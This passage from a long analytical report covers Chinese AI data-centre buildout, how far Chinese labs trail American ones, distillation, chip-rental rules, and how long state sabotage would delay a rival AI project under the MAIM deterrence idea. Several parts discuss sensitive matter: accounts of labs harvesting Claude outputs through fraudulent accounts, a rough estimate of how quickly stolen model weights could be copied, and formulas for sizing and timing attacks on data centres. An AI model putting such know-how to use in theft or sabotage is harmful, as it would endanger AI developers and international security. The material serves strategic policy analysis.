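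The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab on 6 August and called it the largest in the world, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The campus's planned total is two gigawatts. Neither site is among the two that Cottier and Bye thought could match Horinger.

Inner Mongolia's government has even larger plans. The region intends to invest 731 billion yuan (about $100 billion) in computing, and projects already running account for only 7.5% of that, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). In May 2026 the region had roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity, about as much as xAI's first Memphis data centre. If the rest of the money bought capacity at the same rate, the total would be about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would need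 more than three years to supply the difference at the rate Epoch AI expects it to produce chips with Chinese memory in 2028, even if nobody else in China bought any.

### Does China build faster?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that an American data centre takes about three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, while the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend" (Paoli, Fortune, 2025). His three-year estimate is too high for the best-documented American sites. The table compares their build times with those of the two sites in Inner Mongolia, counting from land clearing.

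| Campus | First building or cluster running | Its power for computers | About 200 MW running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 8 months | 239 MW | 8 months |
| VNET Ulanqab | 15 months | 38 MW | 20 months |
| Abilene | 16 months | 103 MW | 19 months |
| Horinger | 20 months | 42 MW | 38 months (estimate) |

VNET and Crusoe were about equally fast up to 200 megawatts, but Crusoe then went much faster. About 29 months after land clearing, Crusoe's Abilene site had roughly 824 megawatts of computers, while VNET's Horinger site had 42 megawatts. After 32 months, VNET has about 221 megawatts, and its western buildings are taking around two years each.

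VNET's times may also be slightly too short. Epoch AI assumed that VNET's buildings started running three months after their structures were complete, but it usually allows 150 days. Using 150 days would add about two months to both of VNET's times.

The shortage of chips makes Horinger a poor test of how fast Chinese builders can work. Building 4 was structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025, but didn't run until May 2026. Huawei would have had little reason to finish the cooling if it had no chips to install. But a crane still stood over the building in March 2026, so ordinary construction delays could also explain the wait, and satellite images can't distinguish between these explanations.

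A better test is how long each company took to put up its first shell, since that doesn't depend on chips. Crusoe finished its first shell in Abilene six or seven months after land clearing began. VNET had five buildings under way after ten months, but none had a complete roof. This is only one comparison, and the two companies may have done the work in a different order, since VNET's buildings already had their chillers by then.

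Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, give a faster building time for China of 12 months for 100 megawatts. That would be four months faster than Abilene's first building, but not faster than Colossus 2. They have mapped over 1,000 Chinese data centres, far more than Epoch AI has studied, so Horinger and Ulanqab may be slower than average. The 12 months may also be counted from a later point than land clearing. Good records of building times are scarce, and Everlyn and colleagues found that even published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

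Huang may be closer to the truth about the time before construction. VNET announced its agreement with the city of Ulanqab in the same month that it began clearing land. In Abilene, work on the first substation began two years before Crusoe broke ground, and the first building took 40 months from the start of that substation work. But VNET must have negotiated before it signed, and there is no record of when it applied for land or power. Even if the stage before construction is shorter in China, two campuses are too few to measure the difference.

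Any such advantage would matter more if China could get better chips. At Epoch AI's assumed occupancy, Horinger's four finished buildings have about 70 megawatts of unused cooling. A campus with that much spare cooling could add about 80,000 H100-equivalents by installing Nvidia's B200s and B300s, which would match the computing power of all the Ascends now running at Horinger. Huawei is on the American blacklist and couldn't buy them, but other Chinese companies with half-empty data centres could if Washington allowed the sales. They would then have to wait only for the chips to be delivered and installed, which takes months.

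## How far DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories trail the leaders

Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, but by most measurements from 2026, China's best AI models are only four to eight months behind America's. A laboratory with fewer and weaker chips can partly compensate by using better algorithms and learning from models that others have already built.

Chinese laboratories may now be falling further behind. In November 2026 a new American rule restricted the foreign computing power they rent, and American companies were making it harder to train on their models' answers.

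### DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Moonshot AI is a start-up in Beijing. Both publish their main models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough chips can run the models. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train each model, in units of 10²⁴ operations.

| Released | Model | Laboratory | Training computing |
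|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 |
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 4.0 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 |
| April 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | – |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | – |

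Epoch AI's more speculative estimates for American models are 66 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 500 for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored nearly as high with about an eleventh of the computing.

The newest Chinese models are much larger, so following the leaders may be getting more expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of leading-edge models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year.

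### How long the lag is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The company Artificial Analysis publishes another combined index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

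| Follower | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | METR | About 8 months |
| Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 or 6 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 2–6 weeks |

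The METR figure comes from comparing two of METR's time-horizon estimates, about 54 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking and about an hour for the best models as of March 2025.

Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a lag for Kimi K3, but one can be estimated from its ranking, which placed K3 third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 came out in June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). If it was the first model to outscore K3, which was released on 16 July, the lag was two to six weeks. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* also gives a gap of a couple of weeks, and quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks China has caught up.

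The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, puts the model at least four months behind the leaders, with a median guess of six months, and expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they count from different dates. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, American models clearly passed GPT-5.2 only on 5 February 2026, a little over four months before GLM-5.2 came out. The lag is therefore six months if counted from GPT-5.2's release, but a little over four months if counted from when American models passed it.

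Epoch AI measures a follower's lag from when the leaders moved past its level. For 2023 to 2025, it treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. For early 2026, it compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with America because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. It found a lag of four months when it counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin, and six months when the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed one.

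The difference in scores suggests a longer lag. In early 2026 the best open-weight model was eight points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points take seven months. Estimates from the same index therefore range from four to seven months, depending on how the lag is defined.

The choice of tests matters even more. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which are private, put it level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. The table shows where the difference came from.

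| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the public mathematics and science tests, so those scores can't show much of a gap. V4 Pro falls well behind on the private tests, whose questions developers can't train for. Developers can raise their scores on public tests by tuning their models to them, and Epoch AI notes that developers of open-weight models seem to do this more aggressively.

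CAISI combines its test results using a method from exam research that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI is not neutral, since it evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Outsiders also can't check its private tests. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it even used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. GLM-5.2 still scored only 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, although Z.ai had presented the two models as close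 in coding.

Kimi K3's results are similarly uneven. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 far behind the most capable models at hacking. In a test built on 41 flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages, those models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. Hacking is only one skill, and the testers did not estimate K3's overall lag.

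Percentages reported in the press are harder to use because they don't measure the gap in time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Three percentage points could be a few weeks' progress on a hard test, or more than a year's on a test where every good model scores close to full marks.

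All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If a leader tests a finished model for four months before release and its follower tests for one, the leader is three months further ahead than the release dates suggest. Some American models never reach the public, so the true lag is probably somewhat longer than the measured one.

The best single estimate of the Chinese laboratories' lag in mid-2026 seems to be about six months. It relies more on CAISI's private tests than on the developers' own results.

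### What six months are worth

METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could handle tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A lag therefore corresponds to this difference in capability:

*Ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)*

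| Lag | Leader's advantage | Follower's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2-fold | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7-fold | 5.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 2.7 hours |

METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, a follower eight months behind had a time horizon a little under half the leader's. The doubling has since sped up, so a follower only four months behind is now at about the same disadvantage. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which trails by fewer months than earlier Chinese models, though each month now brings more progress.

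The conversion assumes that Chinese models trail by as much on METR's software tasks as they do elsewhere. Their weaker results on private programming tests suggest that they may trail by more.

### Why following is quicker than leading

A laboratory that trails the leaders knows that a capability is possible, and often how to achieve it. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It didn't publish the training method, but other laboratories now knew that one existed. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index than o1-mini, one of those first models.

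DeepSeek then published its method along with R1's weights, so the next follower had even less to work out. Moonshot built Kimi K2 with a design very close to DeepSeek V3's, which had been public for about half a year. Open weights also let a laboratory start from someone else's finished model and pay only for further training.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A laboratory puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own to produce similar answers, including the reasoning if it is visible. In an experiment reported in its R1 paper, DeepSeek gave a smaller open model, Qwen-32B, the same kind of practice on problems that had produced R1's reasoning, and the model solved 47% of the questions in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, the model solved 73%. Distillation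 also needed far less computing than practice.

American companies accuse Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by September US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models.

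During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which that model could have learned from indirectly. The three companies that Anthropic named didn't immediately respond to reporters.

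Distillation seems to have helped some laboratories more than others. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used in its own experiment with a small model, so copying Claude can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress unless the company collected far more exchanges than Anthropic detected. Analysts told Osmonbekov that efficiency, as well as distillation, helps explain Chinese progress.

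The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results. A model trained on another's answers learns most about the questions its developer asked, and American companies block many questions about hacking. Mowshowitz also considers K3 partly distilled, and thinks Moonshot is closer to the leaders in the later stages of training than in pre-training. That would fit with distillation, which mostly replaces the later stages.

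Laboratories can learn unpublished methods by hiring researchers from the leaders. In 2025, for example, Wu Yonghui left Google after 17 years to lead AI research at ByteDance. But DeepSeek shows that a laboratory can follow the leaders without many such hires. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the roughly 200 people behind DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China.

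Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would take about six hours to transfer at one gigabit a second. A laboratory that stole them would have the leader's current model without training anything, though it would still need chips to run the model and skilled staff to build the next one.

There is no publicly known case of a Chinese laboratory using weights stolen from a leading American company, but related secrets have been stolen. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such documents can save a trailing laboratory some research, but they don't give it a finished model.

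### The falling cost of a fixed level

An actor that can't copy a model can wait until training an equally good one becomes cheaper. If the computing needed for a given level of capability halves every *h* months, the wait is:

*Wait = h × log₂(original computing ÷ available computing)*

A laboratory with one eighth of the computing first used to reach a given capability must wait for the amount needed to halve three times. Epoch AI's central estimate is that this amount falls to a third each year, which means it halves about every 7.6 months and the wait is about 23 months. At the ends of Epoch AI's range, where the amount falls to a half or a sixth each year, the wait would be 36 or 14 months.

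Pairs of models with similar scores give a rough check on *h*.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months between | Reduction in computing | Implied *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 6-fold | 8 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 3 | 8-fold | 1 month |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 7 | 86-fold | 1 month |

The GPT-4 pair agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate, although its true halving time is shorter than eight months because V3 scored higher than GPT-4. The other two pairs can't reflect general progress in algorithms, because a halving every month would cut the computing needed about 4,000-fold in a year. They probably reflect differences between the laboratories. xAI used a great deal of computing for its result, while DeepSeek and Moonshot had to use less and may have had help from distillation and from tuning to public tests. The formula can therefore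 greatly overestimate how long a skilled follower needs. DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in three months with about an eighth of the computing, whereas the formula predicts 23 months.

The formula is too optimistic in other ways. It counts only the final training run, but laboratories also need computing for failed experiments, for producing training data and for serving users. Reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use, so a model that needed little computing to train can need a lot to run. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot tested K3 at maximum effort, a setting at which it typically produces much more text than its American rivals in similar tests. The formula also assumes that the follower gets the better algorithms. If both the leaders and Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, each follower would have to discover more of these algorithms itself.

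Keeping up with a moving leader is a different calculation. Suppose the leader's computing for training grows fivefold a year and its algorithms improve threefold. Its effective computing then grows 15-fold a year. A follower that grows equally fast, with the same algorithms but an eighth of the computing, stays about nine months behind:

*Lag in months = 12 × log(8) ÷ log(15) ≈ 9*

If the follower's computing stops growing, it gains only from algorithms and falls about seven months further behind every year.

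Something like this may have happened to DeepSeek in 2025. Between R1 in January and V3.2 in December, the computing used to train its main models rose by only 5%, and its score on Epoch AI's index rose by about five points. The leaders, improving at 14 points a year, gained about 12 in the same time. DeepSeek therefore fell about six months further behind in just over ten months, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so the close match means little, but DeepSeek probably did fall further behind. By the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

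### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese laboratories have trained their models mostly on foreign chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that developers had used Western hardware for over 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024. A clear majority of the models made without foreign partners also relied on Nvidia. Companies such as ByteDance and Tencent planned to run their models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

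Export controls stopped Chinese companies from importing the best Nvidia chips, but not from renting them in other countries. A laboratory in Beijing could train a model in a foreign data centre and send only the finished weights home.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

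Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The six-month figure fits Moonshot's record if only K2 (July 2025), K2.5 (January 2026) and K3 (July 2026) count as major. A complete loss of access is the worst case, because the US government may grant some licences and Moonshot may find chips in China.

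Longer intervals between releases increase a laboratory's average lag even if each new model is as close to the leaders as the last. A laboratory's lag is shortest on the day of a release and then grows by a month every month until the next one. If Moonshot releases a model every six months and is six months behind at each release, its lag varies between six and 12 months and averages nine. With a release every 12 months, its lag varies between six and 18 months and averages 12. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese laboratories released good models in between.

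The rule should affect companies sooner than the bans on selling chips and memory to China, which Huawei withstood for up to two years by drawing on its stockpiles, because a company can't stockpile rented computing. Once a company's rental contract ends, it has only the chips it owns, and the effect should become visible when its next large model is due.

*US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that the new rule and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation are already delaying models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The report appeared only a week after the rule took effect, so the blocks may have caused more of the delay so far, unless foreign data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away in advance. If the blocks did cause more of the delay, Chinese laboratories depended on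 American models' answers more than their denials suggest.

Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. On METR's measure, going from six months to nine would increase the leaders' advantage from about threefold to nearly sixfold. The formula also gives a nine-month lag for a follower with an eighth of the leader's computing and no shortcuts. If Chinese laboratories' computing stopped growing, they could be more than nine months behind within about half a year.

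## How long sabotage would delay a rival

Sabotage would slow a rival by damaging the chips, buildings and power supplies it already has, whereas export controls deny it new chips. By a simple estimate, a country that lost half of its AI computing capacity would be set back about seven months, and one that lost 90% about 23 months. Either country would recover much sooner if new chips kept arriving on schedule. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, and experts still dispute how long each attack delayed its target.

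### Why the strategy depends on timing

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named this strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might be able to overpower every other state. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it finished, and they think no state will dare to race ahead if every state expects this.

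The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but if it waits until its rival has superintelligence, it may be too late to act.

Barnett and Scher describe a similar scenario, Threat of Sabotage, in which states might also act because they fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether the arrangement would be stable, and think that depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how easily they can disrupt them, and how long a breakout takes.

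The threat works only if a state can act in time:

*Time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the rival reaches its goal*

If these steps take two months, one month and one month, a state needs four months to stop a project, so it can stop one that is six months from finishing but not one that is three months away.

The attack also has to delay the rival long enough. Suppose a rival is ten months from its goal, each attack sets it back seven months, and the attacker needs a year to prepare the next one. The rival makes five months of net progress each year and reaches its goal after two years, despite two attacks. If the attacker could strike every six months, the rival would never finish. Barnett and Scher wonder whether repeated sabotage is possible, since both sides would strengthen their defences and use up their methods of attack.

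One attack may be enough for a state that only wants time to negotiate or catch up. A country whose laboratories are six months behind, as China's were in mid-2026, would need to delay the leader by about six months to catch up.

### A simple estimate

If a country's computing capacity doubles every *d* months and it loses a share *f* of it, the setback is:

*Setback = d × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))*

Losing half of its computing capacity sets a country back one doubling, and losing three quarters sets it back two. The size of the largest AI data centre has been doubling about every seven months, so seven months is a reasonable value for the doubling time, *d*.

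The formula assumes that the country's capacity keeps doubling every seven months from its new, lower level. This holds only if the attack also cuts the supply of new chips by the same proportion. That could happen if the attack hit chip factories and building sites too, or if the owner paid for new chips with income from old ones.

If the attack leaves the supply alone, the original deliveries keep coming and the country is short only of the chips it lost. To reach *R* times its old capacity, it has to wait until its original plan would have given it *R + f* times that capacity:

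*Delay = d × log₂(1 + f ÷ R)*

| Share lost | Setback if supply shrinks too | Time to regain old capacity if deliveries continue | Delay in reaching four times old capacity if deliveries continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 months | 2.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 4.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 90% | 23 months | 6.5 months | 2.0 months |
| 99% | 47 months | 6.9 months | 2.2 months |

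If deliveries continued, a country that lost all its chips would have as many as before after seven months, because with fast growth most of its future chips haven't been made yet. Attacks on chips alone would do little to stop a project that still needs its chip stock to double several times. They would matter much more to a project that already had enough chips and was close to finishing.

The share *f* has to account for everything the rival could use, not just the cluster it was using. A laboratory that lost its main site might use chips that had been serving customers. By the first formula, a country that lost one of ten equal campuses would be set back only about a month.

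Both formulas also leave out improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for the same performance to a third each year, effective capacity doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven. By the first formula, losing half its computing capacity then sets a rival back 3.6 months, and losing 90% sets it back 12. The true delays are probably somewhat longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

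### What takes longest to replace

A data centre's chips, building and power supply take very different times to replace, but the formulas treat all lost capacity alike. The replacement times below come from the cases in earlier sections.

| Loss | Time to replace | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 7–9 months to make, plus any queue | Taking chips from other users |
| Data centre building | 8–20 months to the first working one | Tents, old factories, rented space |
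| Large transformers | About 2½ years at the average American wait | Temporary units, power made on site |
| Advanced fab | At least 3½ years, at the pace of TSMC's first in Arizona | Stockpiled or imported chips |
| Model weights | Hours if a copy survives, months of training if none does | Backups |

A country that loses several of these at once can replace them in parallel, so the slowest replacement determines the delay. A damaged power supply could keep a data centre idle long after new chips had arrived. But the times in the table are for ordinary commercial projects, and a government in an emergency could shorten them by taking transformers or chips from other projects.

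Losing a fab stops the growth of a country's computing capacity but doesn't reduce the capacity it already has. In 3½ years, capacity that doubles every seven months would grow 64-fold. Over the same period, better algorithms would cut the computing needed for a fixed level of capability about 47-fold. A country with no other source of chips would therefore fall far behind the leaders, but might reach a fixed goal only a little late.

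Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. But an attacker that stopped TSMC's production might cut off its own supply as well. A country that makes most of its chips at home, or can't buy the best ones, would have less to lose.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with America's efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, so Iran's case is a fair test of how long sabotage can delay a rival.

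Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials thought the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, but that other experts doubted this because Iran's enrichment had recovered.

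The first formula gives a delay of only a sixth of a doubling time for an 11% loss of capacity. That would equal 18 months only if Iran's capacity took nine years to double. If the officials were right, most of the delay must have come from something other than broken machines, such as engineers searching for the cause or putting off new installations.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. People disagree about what would have happened without the attack. Supporters give it some of the credit for Iraq still having no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. Critics such as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret programme to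 enrich uranium. An attack on a visible AI project could similarly lead a government to put more money into hidden ones.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, collected the estimates that followed:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the programme |
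| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | A "matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich again |
| Pentagon | One to two years | Setback to the programme |
| US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" | Time to rebuild the three sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons |

Some of these estimates can be true together, since a country can resume enrichment at a small new site long before it has rebuilt the old ones. But the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon do disagree, and President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme made the disagreement political as well.

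According to Middle East Eye, which cites Reuters, American intelligence agencies thought before the strikes that Iran needed three to six months to build a nuclear bomb. After the strikes, they thought it needed nine months to a year, a delay of roughly six months. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the estimate was the same two months later.

The attacks seem to have left the most important material intact. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs after further processing. It may still have that much, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that Iran also retains its technical knowledge. An AI project's weights also take a long time to produce, but they are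 even more likely to survive an attack because the project can keep copies in several places at almost no cost.

These are estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, and Davenport notes that neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to. In the spring of 2026, almost a year after the first strikes, Iran was apparently no closer to a bomb. The prospect of further attacks may be part of the reason, in which case the strikes delayed Iran longer than the physical damage alone would have.

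### Damage to data centres in the Gulf

Fortune (2026) reported that at the start of the 2026 war, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and one landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS described structural damage, power loss, and water damage from putting out fires.

At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that in mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment and promised only an update "in the coming months". AWS had also given up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle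 East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup systems to withstand.

Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. They restored backups or copied the data that was still accessible and resumed work in other regions, so their delay depended on how quickly they could move there.

A large AI training run would be harder to move, because few other sites have enough chips. These were also general cloud data centres in a war zone, where repairs are presumably slower than usual. But the repair time is in line with the estimates for chips and buildings. The data loss also shows that a developer could lose a model altogether if it kept every copy in one region.

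### Spreading out, digging in and copying

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a rival could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centres for the most advanced AI are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that protecting them would take money and time. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build. At that rate, a building like the first one in Abilene would take four to nearly seven years instead of 16 months. So the threat of sabotage could delay a rival that builds underground as a precaution by more than most attacks would.

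This reply will become weaker if dangerous capabilities need fewer chips. If the number needed fell threefold each year, a project that needs a million chips today would need about 37,000 in three years, and many more sites could host it. Barnett and Scher add that if a rival only needed to train an existing model a little further, other states might get no warning.

Better protection could also make a conflict worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns of a dangerously unstable situation if AI projects became so resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage that rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes.

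Backups of a model's weights weaken the strategy, because a developer that has them won't lose its model when it loses a building. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model, which would keep the gap between the countries small and give China less reason to attack. One of the paper's defenders, commenting on their essay, counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale.

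### What rivals can see

A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal suggests. For example, estimates of Horinger's computing capacity based on satellite images could easily be off by a factor of two, and the images can't show what the chips are doing.

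Even if rivals can see a project, there may be no obvious moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could advance in steps too small to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a line at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems develop the next generation by themselves. They also argue that a vague line can deter. For example, the United States has never defined which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that line.

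MAIM's proponents reply to the complaint about visibility that it applies to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that states could agree on inspections. That's true, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage any more effective until states agree on them. Barnett and Scher also point out that security has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and disrupt it.

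### If progress speeds up near the end

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that automated AI research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. If detection, decision and action take four months in total, as assumed above, a state could stop a process that took a year but not one that took six weeks.

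Faster progress also shortens the delay an attack causes. If effective computing capacity doubled every month, losing 90% of it would delay a rival by only 3.3 months, by the first formula. This may understate the delay, because automated researchers run on chips, so an attack would slow the research too. At that pace, a 3.3-month delay would still mean a tenfold difference in effective capacity.

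So the threat of sabotage works best early, when rivals have time to act but the danger is least certain. States with poor intelligence on their rivals might therefore attack too soon, a risk that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, raised.

### Would states carry out the threat?

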